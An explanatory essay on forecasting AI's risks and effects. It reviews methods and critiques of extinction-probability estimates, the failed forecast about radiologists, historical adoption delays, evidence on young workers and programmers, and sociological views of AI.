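*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published estimates and rates the methods behind them. The table gives each method's rating for rigour and one of its weaknesses.

| Method | Rigour | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General philosophical arguments | Very low | Use no evidence about particular dangers |
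| Extrapolation from past events | Low | The same data can support very different answers |
| Fault trees, which map how failures combine | Medium | Handle connected failures poorly |
| Bayesian networks, which include those connections | Medium to high | Depend on the starting probabilities when evidence is scarce |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | Few people can do it well, and most models are not meant for extreme cases |
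| One person's opinion | Low to medium | People are overconfident |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Experts may share the same biases |
| Giving more weight to some experts | Low to medium | Nobody has a track record on extinction |
| Structured discussion, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Slow, and people may feel pressure to agree |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Cannot pay anyone after extinction |

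The best-known philosophical argument is the doomsday argument. If you are a random member of all the humans who will ever live, there is a 95 percent chance that you are not among the first 5 percent. About 117 billion people have been born so far, so with 95 percent confidence the final total will be below 20 times that, or about 2.3 trillion. The reasoning is the same whether or not nuclear weapons exist, which is a good reason to distrust it as a forecast. Different versions have put the chance of extinction anywhere from below 2.5 percent within 5,100 years to 20 percent within a century.

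Extrapolation uses evidence, but there is little evidence about rare events. If an asteroid of some size has a 0.4 percent chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67 percent chance that a century of records contains no impact (0.996¹⁰⁰). Counting near misses adds evidence. The historical record is also biased, because it cannot include a disaster that killed everyone. Estimates also depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

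An estimate can also be badly wrong if it treats connected failures as independent. Suppose a laboratory has two safety systems, each with a 1 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 percent, but if a power cut can disable both, it may be nearly 1 percent. Engineers can trace the wiring, and sociologists who study accidents can find out whether the same staff neglect both systems.

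Almost half of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. Beard and colleagues recommended more structured discussion, and the XPT provided it two years later. The XPT gave researchers better records of why people disagreed, but its participants did not agree on a probability of extinction.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

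- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows how likely people are to lose control of a very capable machine.
- **Deduction from a theory.** Astronomers can calculate how often large asteroids strike from the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.
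- **Opinion.** We might trust a forecaster's judgement because of a good record, but a record on ordinary events does not show skill at estimating rare ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the probability of human extinction "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, a 48-fold range, while the medians of the experts and the superforecasters differed by a factor of eight. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because worried people are more likely to study the subject. Of the tournament's participants, 42 percent of experts and 9 percent of superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has paid for much of the research on existential risk.

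If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters, because domain experts had done worse in earlier research. The 2025 results don't support that choice for this tournament, because the experts' forecasts about AI were less wrong than the superforecasters'.

Their conclusion is mainly about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a guess is not such a reason even if it happens to be right. They don't object to forecasting extinction as research, and they think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can inform policy.

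The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a policy would cost the world $100 billion and cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the policy is worth its cost when the risk is above 0.0125 percent (100 billion ÷ (0.1 × 8 quadrillion)). A government that rejects the policy as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Beard and colleagues similarly argue that setting priorities among dangers, or accepting one risk to reduce another, requires some quantification.

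In this example, the dispute between the XPT's groups matters only if the threshold falls between their medians. Both medians are far above 0.0125 percent, so both groups should support the $100 billion policy. If the policy cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be 1.25 percent, and only the experts should support it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that such sums can justify almost anything, because the stakes are so large that even a tiny probability outweighs ordinary costs. The "tenth" in the example is also a guess. They therefore recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay answered that the risk is uncertain and could also be high, so the policies should be helpful in that case too. The reader also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently expected restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. That is itself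 a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no better reference class than the ones they reject.

The reply shows that governments cannot avoid judging the risk, but it does not make any particular estimate reliable. A forecaster can account for both points by publishing the range of credible estimates and the threshold at which a decision would change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) comes close to this by using the XPT's forecasts as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophes while stressing that the XPT's two groups of forecasters disagree substantially.

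### "Democratising Risk"

Some critics object less to the numbers than to the people and ideas behind them. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, wrote as members of two of the field's main research centres, at Oxford and Cambridge. Their target was what they called the techno-utopian approach, the field's oldest and most influential strand, which they associated above all with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It combines three beliefs:

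- total utilitarianism, on which the best future is the one with the most well-being in total, whoever enjoys it
- transhumanism, which sees value in going beyond the limits of human biology
- strong longtermism, on which effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now

Cremer and Kemp argued that these values are hidden in the definition of existential risk. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord instead wrote of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without specifying what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can identify threats to this potential until someone specifies what it is.

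Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and journalists have often reported this as the chance of extinction. Some of the difference between his figure and the superforecasters' 1 percent may arise because the two forecasts define the outcome differently. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. The XPT kept the two separate because its question was about how many people would be alive.

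Another argument was that the field neglects established risk analysis. Its best-known books discuss whether each of a list of dangers could kill everyone, and so give little space to why societies are fragile. Cremer and Kemp thought this approach favours speculative dangers such as AI over better-documented ones such as climate change, because it is easier to imagine a complete story in which AI kills everyone. They also accused the field of treating new technology as inevitable. Their counterexample was weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War and which a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed. If they are right, forecasts that ignore decisions to restrict technology will overestimate some risks, much as Kennedy's forecast did for nuclear weapons.

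Cremer and Kemp also called the field unrepresentative. Billionaires have paid for much of it, most of its members work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and moral philosophers hold many of its senior positions. They cited theoretical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group solves problems better than a uniform group of more able people.

The forecasting evidence modestly supports this. The XPT's combined forecasts were more accurate than those of most individuals, but neither of its groups was clearly more accurate than the other, and multidisciplinary teams had only a small advantage in the Forecasting Collaborative. The argument from legitimacy does not depend on accuracy, because other people would have a claim to decide which risks to accept even if Oxford philosophers made perfect forecasts.

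Cremer and Kemp warned that fear of extinction could justify dangerous measures. Bostrom had considered constant surveillance of everyone as a defence against technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation. Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency, and an authoritarian state could itself become a catastrophe.

Their main remedies were to state moral assumptions openly, borrow methods from disaster research, recruit a wider range of people and submit policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. Citizens are well placed to say how much risk they will accept, but less well placed to estimate that risk. When the XPT's organisers surveyed the public, respondents gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An assembly with time to hear evidence might do better than a survey, though nobody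 has yet tested this for extinction.

### A volcanic eruption in three different worlds

Disaster researchers divide a risk into the hazard, which is the event that can do harm; the exposure, which is the people and things within its reach; and the vulnerability, which is how badly it hurts them. Many add the response, since what people do afterwards can reduce or worsen the harm.

In 1815 the volcano Tambora erupted in Indonesia, and the following summer was so cold that harvests failed in Europe and North America. Suppose a similar eruption has a 15 percent chance by 2100. The figures in this table are invented, and the eruption is the same in every row.

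| World at the time | People short of food (exposure) | Share who die (vulnerability) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large grain stocks and open trade | 2 billion | 0.5% | 10 million |
| Small stocks and bans on exports | 2 billion | 5% | 100 million |
| The same, during a major war | 4.5 billion | 20% | 900 million |

Only the last row meets the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. Its probability is 15 percent multiplied by the chance that the row's conditions hold when the volcano erupts. The superforecasters gave 0.05 percent for a catastrophe from natural causes other than disease, such as eruptions and asteroids. To agree with them, a forecaster who accepted this example would have to put the chance of the last row's conditions below about 1 in 300 (0.05 ÷ 15). Historians of famine and economists who study grain markets could help judge whether that is reasonable.

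The table also shows what governments could do. Nobody can prevent the eruption, but larger grain stocks and an agreement not to ban exports would prevent most of the deaths in the second row. A single probability does not show this. Cremer and Kemp point out that even modest eruptions can cause disasters by disrupting vital infrastructure. They also give an example of a response that creates danger. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very fast.

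Disaster research improves estimates of the probability of extinction, but someone still has to judge how likely each outcome is. This is easier for volcanoes than for AI, because researchers have records of past eruptions and famines. The same kinds of questions still apply to AI, such as which power stations an AI system controls and how quickly operators could run them without it.

### Replies from the field

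Some researchers had already done what Cremer and Kemp asked for. Beard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a global catastrophe usually needs a triggering event, a collapse that spreads it and a failure to contain it. The same year, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg treated prevention, response and resilience as separate layers of protection in "Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction".

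Cremer and Kemp acknowledged such work but said that few people used it. As evidence, they noted that a 2018 paper on hazard, vulnerability and exposure had 24 citations, while two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 between them. They admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Bostrom's papers were published in 2002 and 2013 and had much longer to collect citations. Per paper per year, the difference shrinks from about 44-fold to about fivefold, which is still large.

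Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley replied to a similar criticism about values in "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (2023). They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of people alive today, already justifies spending far more on prevention than governments do now. Their calculation works like the $100 billion example above and doesn't depend on longtermism or transhumanism. It still requires a probability, so it answers Cremer and Kemp's objection about values but not Narayanan and Kapoor's about evidence.

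### "Calamity Theory"

The humanities scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods criticised the field in *Calamity Theory: Three Critiques of Existential Risk* (2021). They objected to its mixture of utilitarian ethics, statistics and enthusiasm for a future beyond humanity. They also argued that it overlooks that some communities and ways of life are in much more danger than others.

The point about communities can affect the accuracy of forecasts of catastrophe. In the volcano example, the number of deaths depends on who runs short of food and how poor they are, and a world average would hide both. That point matters less for the probability of extinction, because extinction leaves almost no survivors anywhere.

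Deciding what to count as a global catastrophe is also a value judgment. A disaster that killed nine-tenths of a people numbering 5 million would kill about 0.05 percent of humanity, far below the XPT's threshold of 10 percent. A forecaster could estimate the chance of a global catastrophe perfectly and still leave out the destruction of an entire culture. Many Indigenous peoples have already lived through something close to that. Better statistics would not correct the omission, because it comes from the definition.

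Their objection to transhumanism is also mostly about values, but it can change the estimated probability of extinction. Suppose that over several centuries people gradually replaced their bodies with machines until no biological humans were left. Bostrom might see this as humanity fulfilling its potential, while others would call it extinction. Two forecasters who agreed completely about what would happen could therefore give different probabilities of extinction, one near 0 and the other near 100 percent.

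## Forecasts of what AI does to work and society

Forecasts about jobs can prove wrong within a decade, so forecasters can learn from them sooner than from forecasts of extinction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to Inside Story, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then said it might take ten.

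Hinton made both a capability forecast, that software would soon read scans better than radiologists, and an impact forecast, that hospitals would then need few new radiologists. His advice depended on the impact forecast. Rapid progress in image recognition was good evidence for the capability forecast but little evidence for the impact forecast.

### Better readings and more radiologists

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women shows how far AI had come by the end of Hinton's ten years. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. For the other half, AI software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist then read most of these, and two read those with the highest scores.

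Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, although chance could explain that difference. Interim results had shown that AI cut reading work by 44 percent.

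A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so it did not test AI alone. In 2025 Narayanan went further and wrote, in a remark the programmer Simon Willison reposted, that he knew of no task on which radiologists beat AI. If so, Hinton's forecast of five years was too short, and his forecast of ten was about right. But most AI radiology programs look for only a few conditions, and the economist Joshua Gans points out that somebody has to choose the right program.

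The forecast of AI's impact on radiologists' jobs failed. In "AI isn't replacing radiologists" (2025), Deena Mousa reported that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent over the same period, so the real increase was about 9 percent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000. CNN cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

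If American hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would now have several thousand fewer of them. Training takes about five years after medical school, so the doctors who started between 2016 and 2020 have had time to finish. At roughly 1,100 places a year, those intakes alone supplied about 5,500 radiologists.

One reason for the failure is that radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting scans. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients, decide which scans to order and supervise the people who run the machines. If AI halved the reading time, the total work per scan would fall by a sixth, and hospitals would still need the same number of radiologists if doctors ordered 20 percent more scans. Even if reading took no time, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before if doctors ordered 50 percent more scans.

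Demand has grown this way before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one study found that radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose by 98 percent within a year. Doctors responded by ordering more scans per patient, partly because they now got the results the same day.

Regulation and liability also protect the job. In the United States, a company needs new approval when it retrains a model, and a hospital that let software sign its reports would need an insurer for the software's mistakes. These protections are less permanent than the demand for scans because a legislature could remove them.

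Much of this evidence was available when Hinton spoke. A Canadian team had published the 36 percent time figure in 2013, and the switch from film was more than a decade old. A health economist could have corrected the impact forecast without knowing anything about neural networks. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* summarises a later interview in which Hinton said he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

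Klenske (2025) reports that, nine years after the forecast, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told a radiologists' conference that what people expect of a technology and what happens "tend to be very different". To use this observation, a forecaster would also need to know in which direction the expectations are wrong.

### From steam shafts to electric motors

The best-known historical argument for slow effects comes from "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric power to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 1920.

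In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Builders stacked the floors to keep every machine close to the engine. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But the new layout required new buildings, and an owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait.

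Productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors. His comparison of computers with electric motors implied that the gains from computers would also come late. American productivity growth rose from about 1995, although it fell back a decade later. David was right about the direction when many economists suspected that computers were overrated. But he gave no date and warned against pressing the analogy too far, so this is a modest success for forecasting from history.

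Narayanan and Kapoor extended this argument to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, divides the process into four stages:

1. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model.
2. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor.
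3. Early users try the products, for example to make simple apps.
4. Firms, professions and laws adapt.

Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, and better models mainly raise the limit for the first stage. A hospital can install a new model in an afternoon but may need years to change who signs the reports.

The expectation that this will take decades comes from a small reference class, and the same history also supports an earlier date.

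| Technology | Starting point | Main gains in productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1850 | About 80 years |
| Electricity in American factories | Edison's station, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers in the United States | First microprocessor, 1971 | From 1995 | About 25 years |

Averaging the delays gives a forecast of about 50 years for AI. Extrapolating the trend, with each delay 50 to 60 percent as long as the one before, gives 12 to 15 years, or the mid-2030s if the clock started with ChatGPT in 2022. The trend is fragile because it depends on the starting dates. If computers started with the first commercial machines in 1951, their delay was about 45 years and the delays stopped shrinking after electricity. Historians can describe each case well but have no agreed rule for choosing the starting points.

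### Has AI spread faster?

One objection is that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did. In 1899, 17 years after Edison's station opened, about 3 percent of American homes had electric light. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, more than a billion people use AI.

Narayanan replies that the number of users is a poor measure of use. He cites survey evidence that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. Those figures date from 2024, before agents could finish long programming tasks, so they are now too low, at least for programmers. AI also had an advantage over electricity because people could use it on phones and internet connections they already had. Video calls spread easily in 2020, half a century after the Picturephone, for much the same reason.

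The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) looked at how people use generative AI day to day. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, he told a meeting of historians that people were adopting it "in the most normal way imaginable". He was describing adoption so far, which leaves open whether more capable systems will be adopted the same way.

AI might be able to redesign the workplaces that adopt it, whereas electric motors could not redesign factories. The writer Derek Thompson observes that cars changed the world without transforming themselves into fighter jets. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous blogger, argues that nobody has explained why AI could not do any given human job, including managing other AIs. If AI lacks a skill, a company can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. On this view, AI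 could also do the work involved in the slow stages of adoption.

Narayanan now accepts much of the premise. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, including deciding what to do next, because they will not want to hand unforeseeable risks to a machine. The dispute has therefore moved from what AI can do to what people will let it do. Benchmarks cannot measure the latter, but sociologists and political scientists know something about it.

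AI companies offer early evidence of how fast organisations can adapt to AI, because they have few regulators and their staff know the tools. Anthropic estimated that its model led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Even so, such a large rise in six months is hard to reconcile with the idea that organisations always adapt slowly, though hospitals and courts may still take decades.

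The argument from slow adoption also does not cover misuse. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker need not wait for any organisation to change its procedures. They hope instead that stronger defences will protect against misuse.

### Young workers and programmers

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The five-year period ends in 2030. American unemployment was still below 5 percent in spring 2026, but the overall rate could be low even if people looking for a first job were having trouble finding one.

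Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, accounts for part of the decline.

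The French findings are compatible with each other, because a drop in hiring can be serious for young people while hardly changing a firm's headcount. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees hires 100 people a year, 30 of them young. If it hires a fifth fewer young people, it takes on six fewer, or 0.6 percent of its staff.

Counting layoffs would miss the same effect. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, examined layoffs that technology companies had blamed on AI and found other causes, such as over-hiring during the pandemic or pressure from an investor. New York State asks companies to tick a box on layoff notices if AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent had made them because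 of AI already in use. The cuts made in anticipation are an example of a forecast helping to cause some of the predicted job losses.

This is good evidence against a wave of mass layoffs so far. It is weaker evidence that AI has had little effect, because Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI acts mainly through slower hiring. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of American software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that gap would mean roughly 9 percent fewer jobs than otherwise.

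To explain why programmers still have work, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and checking and answering for the result. AI has sped up mainly the middle part. They cite research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more software releases. The numbers fit together if writing code originally took about 26 percent of the time. Making that part eight times faster shortens the whole job to 77 percent of its former length (0.74 + 0.26 ÷ 8), which allows 30 percent more output. Even instant coding would then allow only about 35 percent more. (Earlier studies had put coding at anywhere from 9 to 61 percent of developers' time.)

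Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads. A study by He and colleagues looks more favourable to AI. They followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that developers later reversed did not increase.

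The two results may not conflict, since a proposed change comes well before a release. Employees with a target to meet may also split their work into smaller changes. Neither study shows what will happen when AI can both write and check code. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people accountable even then, through law and professional norms. This is again a forecast about institutions.

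### Language models and bureaucracies

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks both "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" leave out most of what matters. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, based on a 2025 lecture, he complains that computer scientists have few specific ideas about AI's social consequences. He, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans propose comparing large AI models to markets and bureaucracies rather than to intelligent beings.

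Prices, census forms and language models all summarise more information than anyone could handle. A baker can learn from the price of wheat that it has become scarce, without learning why. A census form reduces a family to a few categories. A language model summarises an enormous body of writing, so its users draw on the work of millions of authors.

Every summary omits information, and the omission can benefit one group at another's expense. Farrell and Shalizi give an example in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend barely qualified for the better grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to campaign against something that looked like a technical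 standard.

Farrell and Shalizi apply the same reasoning to governments, and question some writers' expectation that AI will carry out a leader's orders without officials distorting them. In China, provincial officials already manipulate the statistics by which their superiors judge them. If those superiors start to rely on reports from a language model, junior officials can slant the documents that the model reads. Farrell and Shalizi do not say whether the superiors or the junior officials will win, and argue that it will depend on details of the technology and of who controls access to it.

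They also recount a case in which a forecast was given as a reason for policy. Soon after the 2024 American election, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether dismissing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it did not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and make most of those jobs unnecessary. Even someone who believed that date should have asked what would happen if AGI came a few years later.

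Farrell and Shalizi write that the consequences of AI are impossible to predict, but that researchers can map them as they happen. Their position is more modest than the claim that forecasters need sociology to be credible. Farrell also admits that the social sciences "aren't anywhere near ready to do the job". Economics, sociology and political science grew out of the upheavals of the nineteenth century, and he sees no comparable discipline for AI.

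Some of their claims would nevertheless make good forecasts. They expect language models that summarise public comments on a proposed law to capture the common complaints and miss the rare, surprising ones. A researcher could test this by adding three comments about an unknown problem to 10,000 ordinary ones. The results should be compared with what officials do now. An official who reads a random 100 comments has a 3 percent chance of seeing any of the three, so a model could miss them often and still be an improvement.

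Their broader claim, that statistical models handle anything genuinely new badly, has held up less well. Four months after they published it, an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematics may be unusual, though, because a computer can check a proof but not whether an official has understood an odd case.

### A forecast made of social mechanisms

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, comes closer to a sociological forecast in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control of the economy, culture and the state to AI. In one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. In another, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, institutions slowly stop serving people because they no longer depend on them. Jedlička objects that these scenarios, in which nobody strikes, riots or wins an election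 by promising to stop this loss of control, contain only feedback that makes matters worse.

This is a fair criticism of the model's structure, similar to the complaint that World3 left out people's ability to adapt. He lists the missing mechanisms. People act on their beliefs about AI, true or not. People who lose from AI organise, as do people whose living depends on it. Early technical and legal choices become hard to reverse, and countries with different institutions diverge. Some people grow attached to AI companions, while others resist anything that seems to limit their freedom.

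He calls one possible result a "social singularity", in which the expectation of superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect AI development before any such system exists. A forecast of superhuman AI could therefore make itself false.

To find out what Jedlička predicts, one can ask which observations would count against each claim.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will more likely than not take different paths in different political systems | Europe, China and the United States end up with similar uses of AI and similar job losses |
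| European welfare states may absorb job losses with less conflict | After similar losses, Europe has more strikes and unrest over AI than the United States |
| Skilled workers may organise more effectively than earlier victims of automation | Exposed professions lose many jobs without new unions, strikes or protective laws |
| Attachment will make some people defend AI, and resentment will make others oppose it | Almost nothing |
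| A social singularity may stop superhuman AI, or fail to | Nothing |

The first three claims could become forecasts if someone added dates, measures and probabilities. The last two allow opposite outcomes, so no result could change our confidence in them much. Jedlička acknowledges that the timing of upheavals is hard to predict and that his framework is not a complete predictive model. He wants to widen the range of futures that forecasters consider.

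Jedlička's historical cases do not establish how strong resistance to AI will be. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, but he accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived. European opponents of genetically modified crops were far more successful. To estimate the chance that protest will slow AI, a forecaster would need a list of technologies that met organised resistance, including the many cases where it failed. Historians could compile this list, which would help more with the estimate than proposing another mechanism.

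### The missing quadrant

Narayanan and Kapoor have refined their position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that their framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems improving themselves. The framework is therefore a conditional forecast, and the hardest question, how likely such a discontinuity is, has to be answered with other evidence.

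In November, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes its outlook. The paper sorts opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation. In the founders' view, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the power seriously, while defenders of existing professions and rules tend to take only the obstacles seriously. The founders place themselves among the few who take both seriously.

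They concede to the first camp that AI is transformative, that its abilities will probably keep improving quickly, and that the prospect of AI automating AI research deserves serious study. But they doubt that such automation is close. They cite their own tests, in which experts rejected research papers produced by AI agents, and see a "growing chasm" between tasks a computer can mark and open-ended ones. METR's evidence that AI is getting better at designing tests suggests that this gap may not last.

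They agree with the second camp that organisations will determine the pace more than capabilities will, that institutions provide stability, and that slowing down can provide useful time. But they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues no longer say how many years the changes will take, so their new position is harder to score than their 2025 estimate of "decades". Its main practical advantage is that it treats obstacles as changeable. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, patients will still wait years for clinical trials. The group asks whether regulators could safely make the trials faster, whereas an enthusiast may ignore the wait and a sceptic may assume it is fixed. A forecast of when AI will cure a disease therefore depends partly on whether anyone reforms the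 trials.
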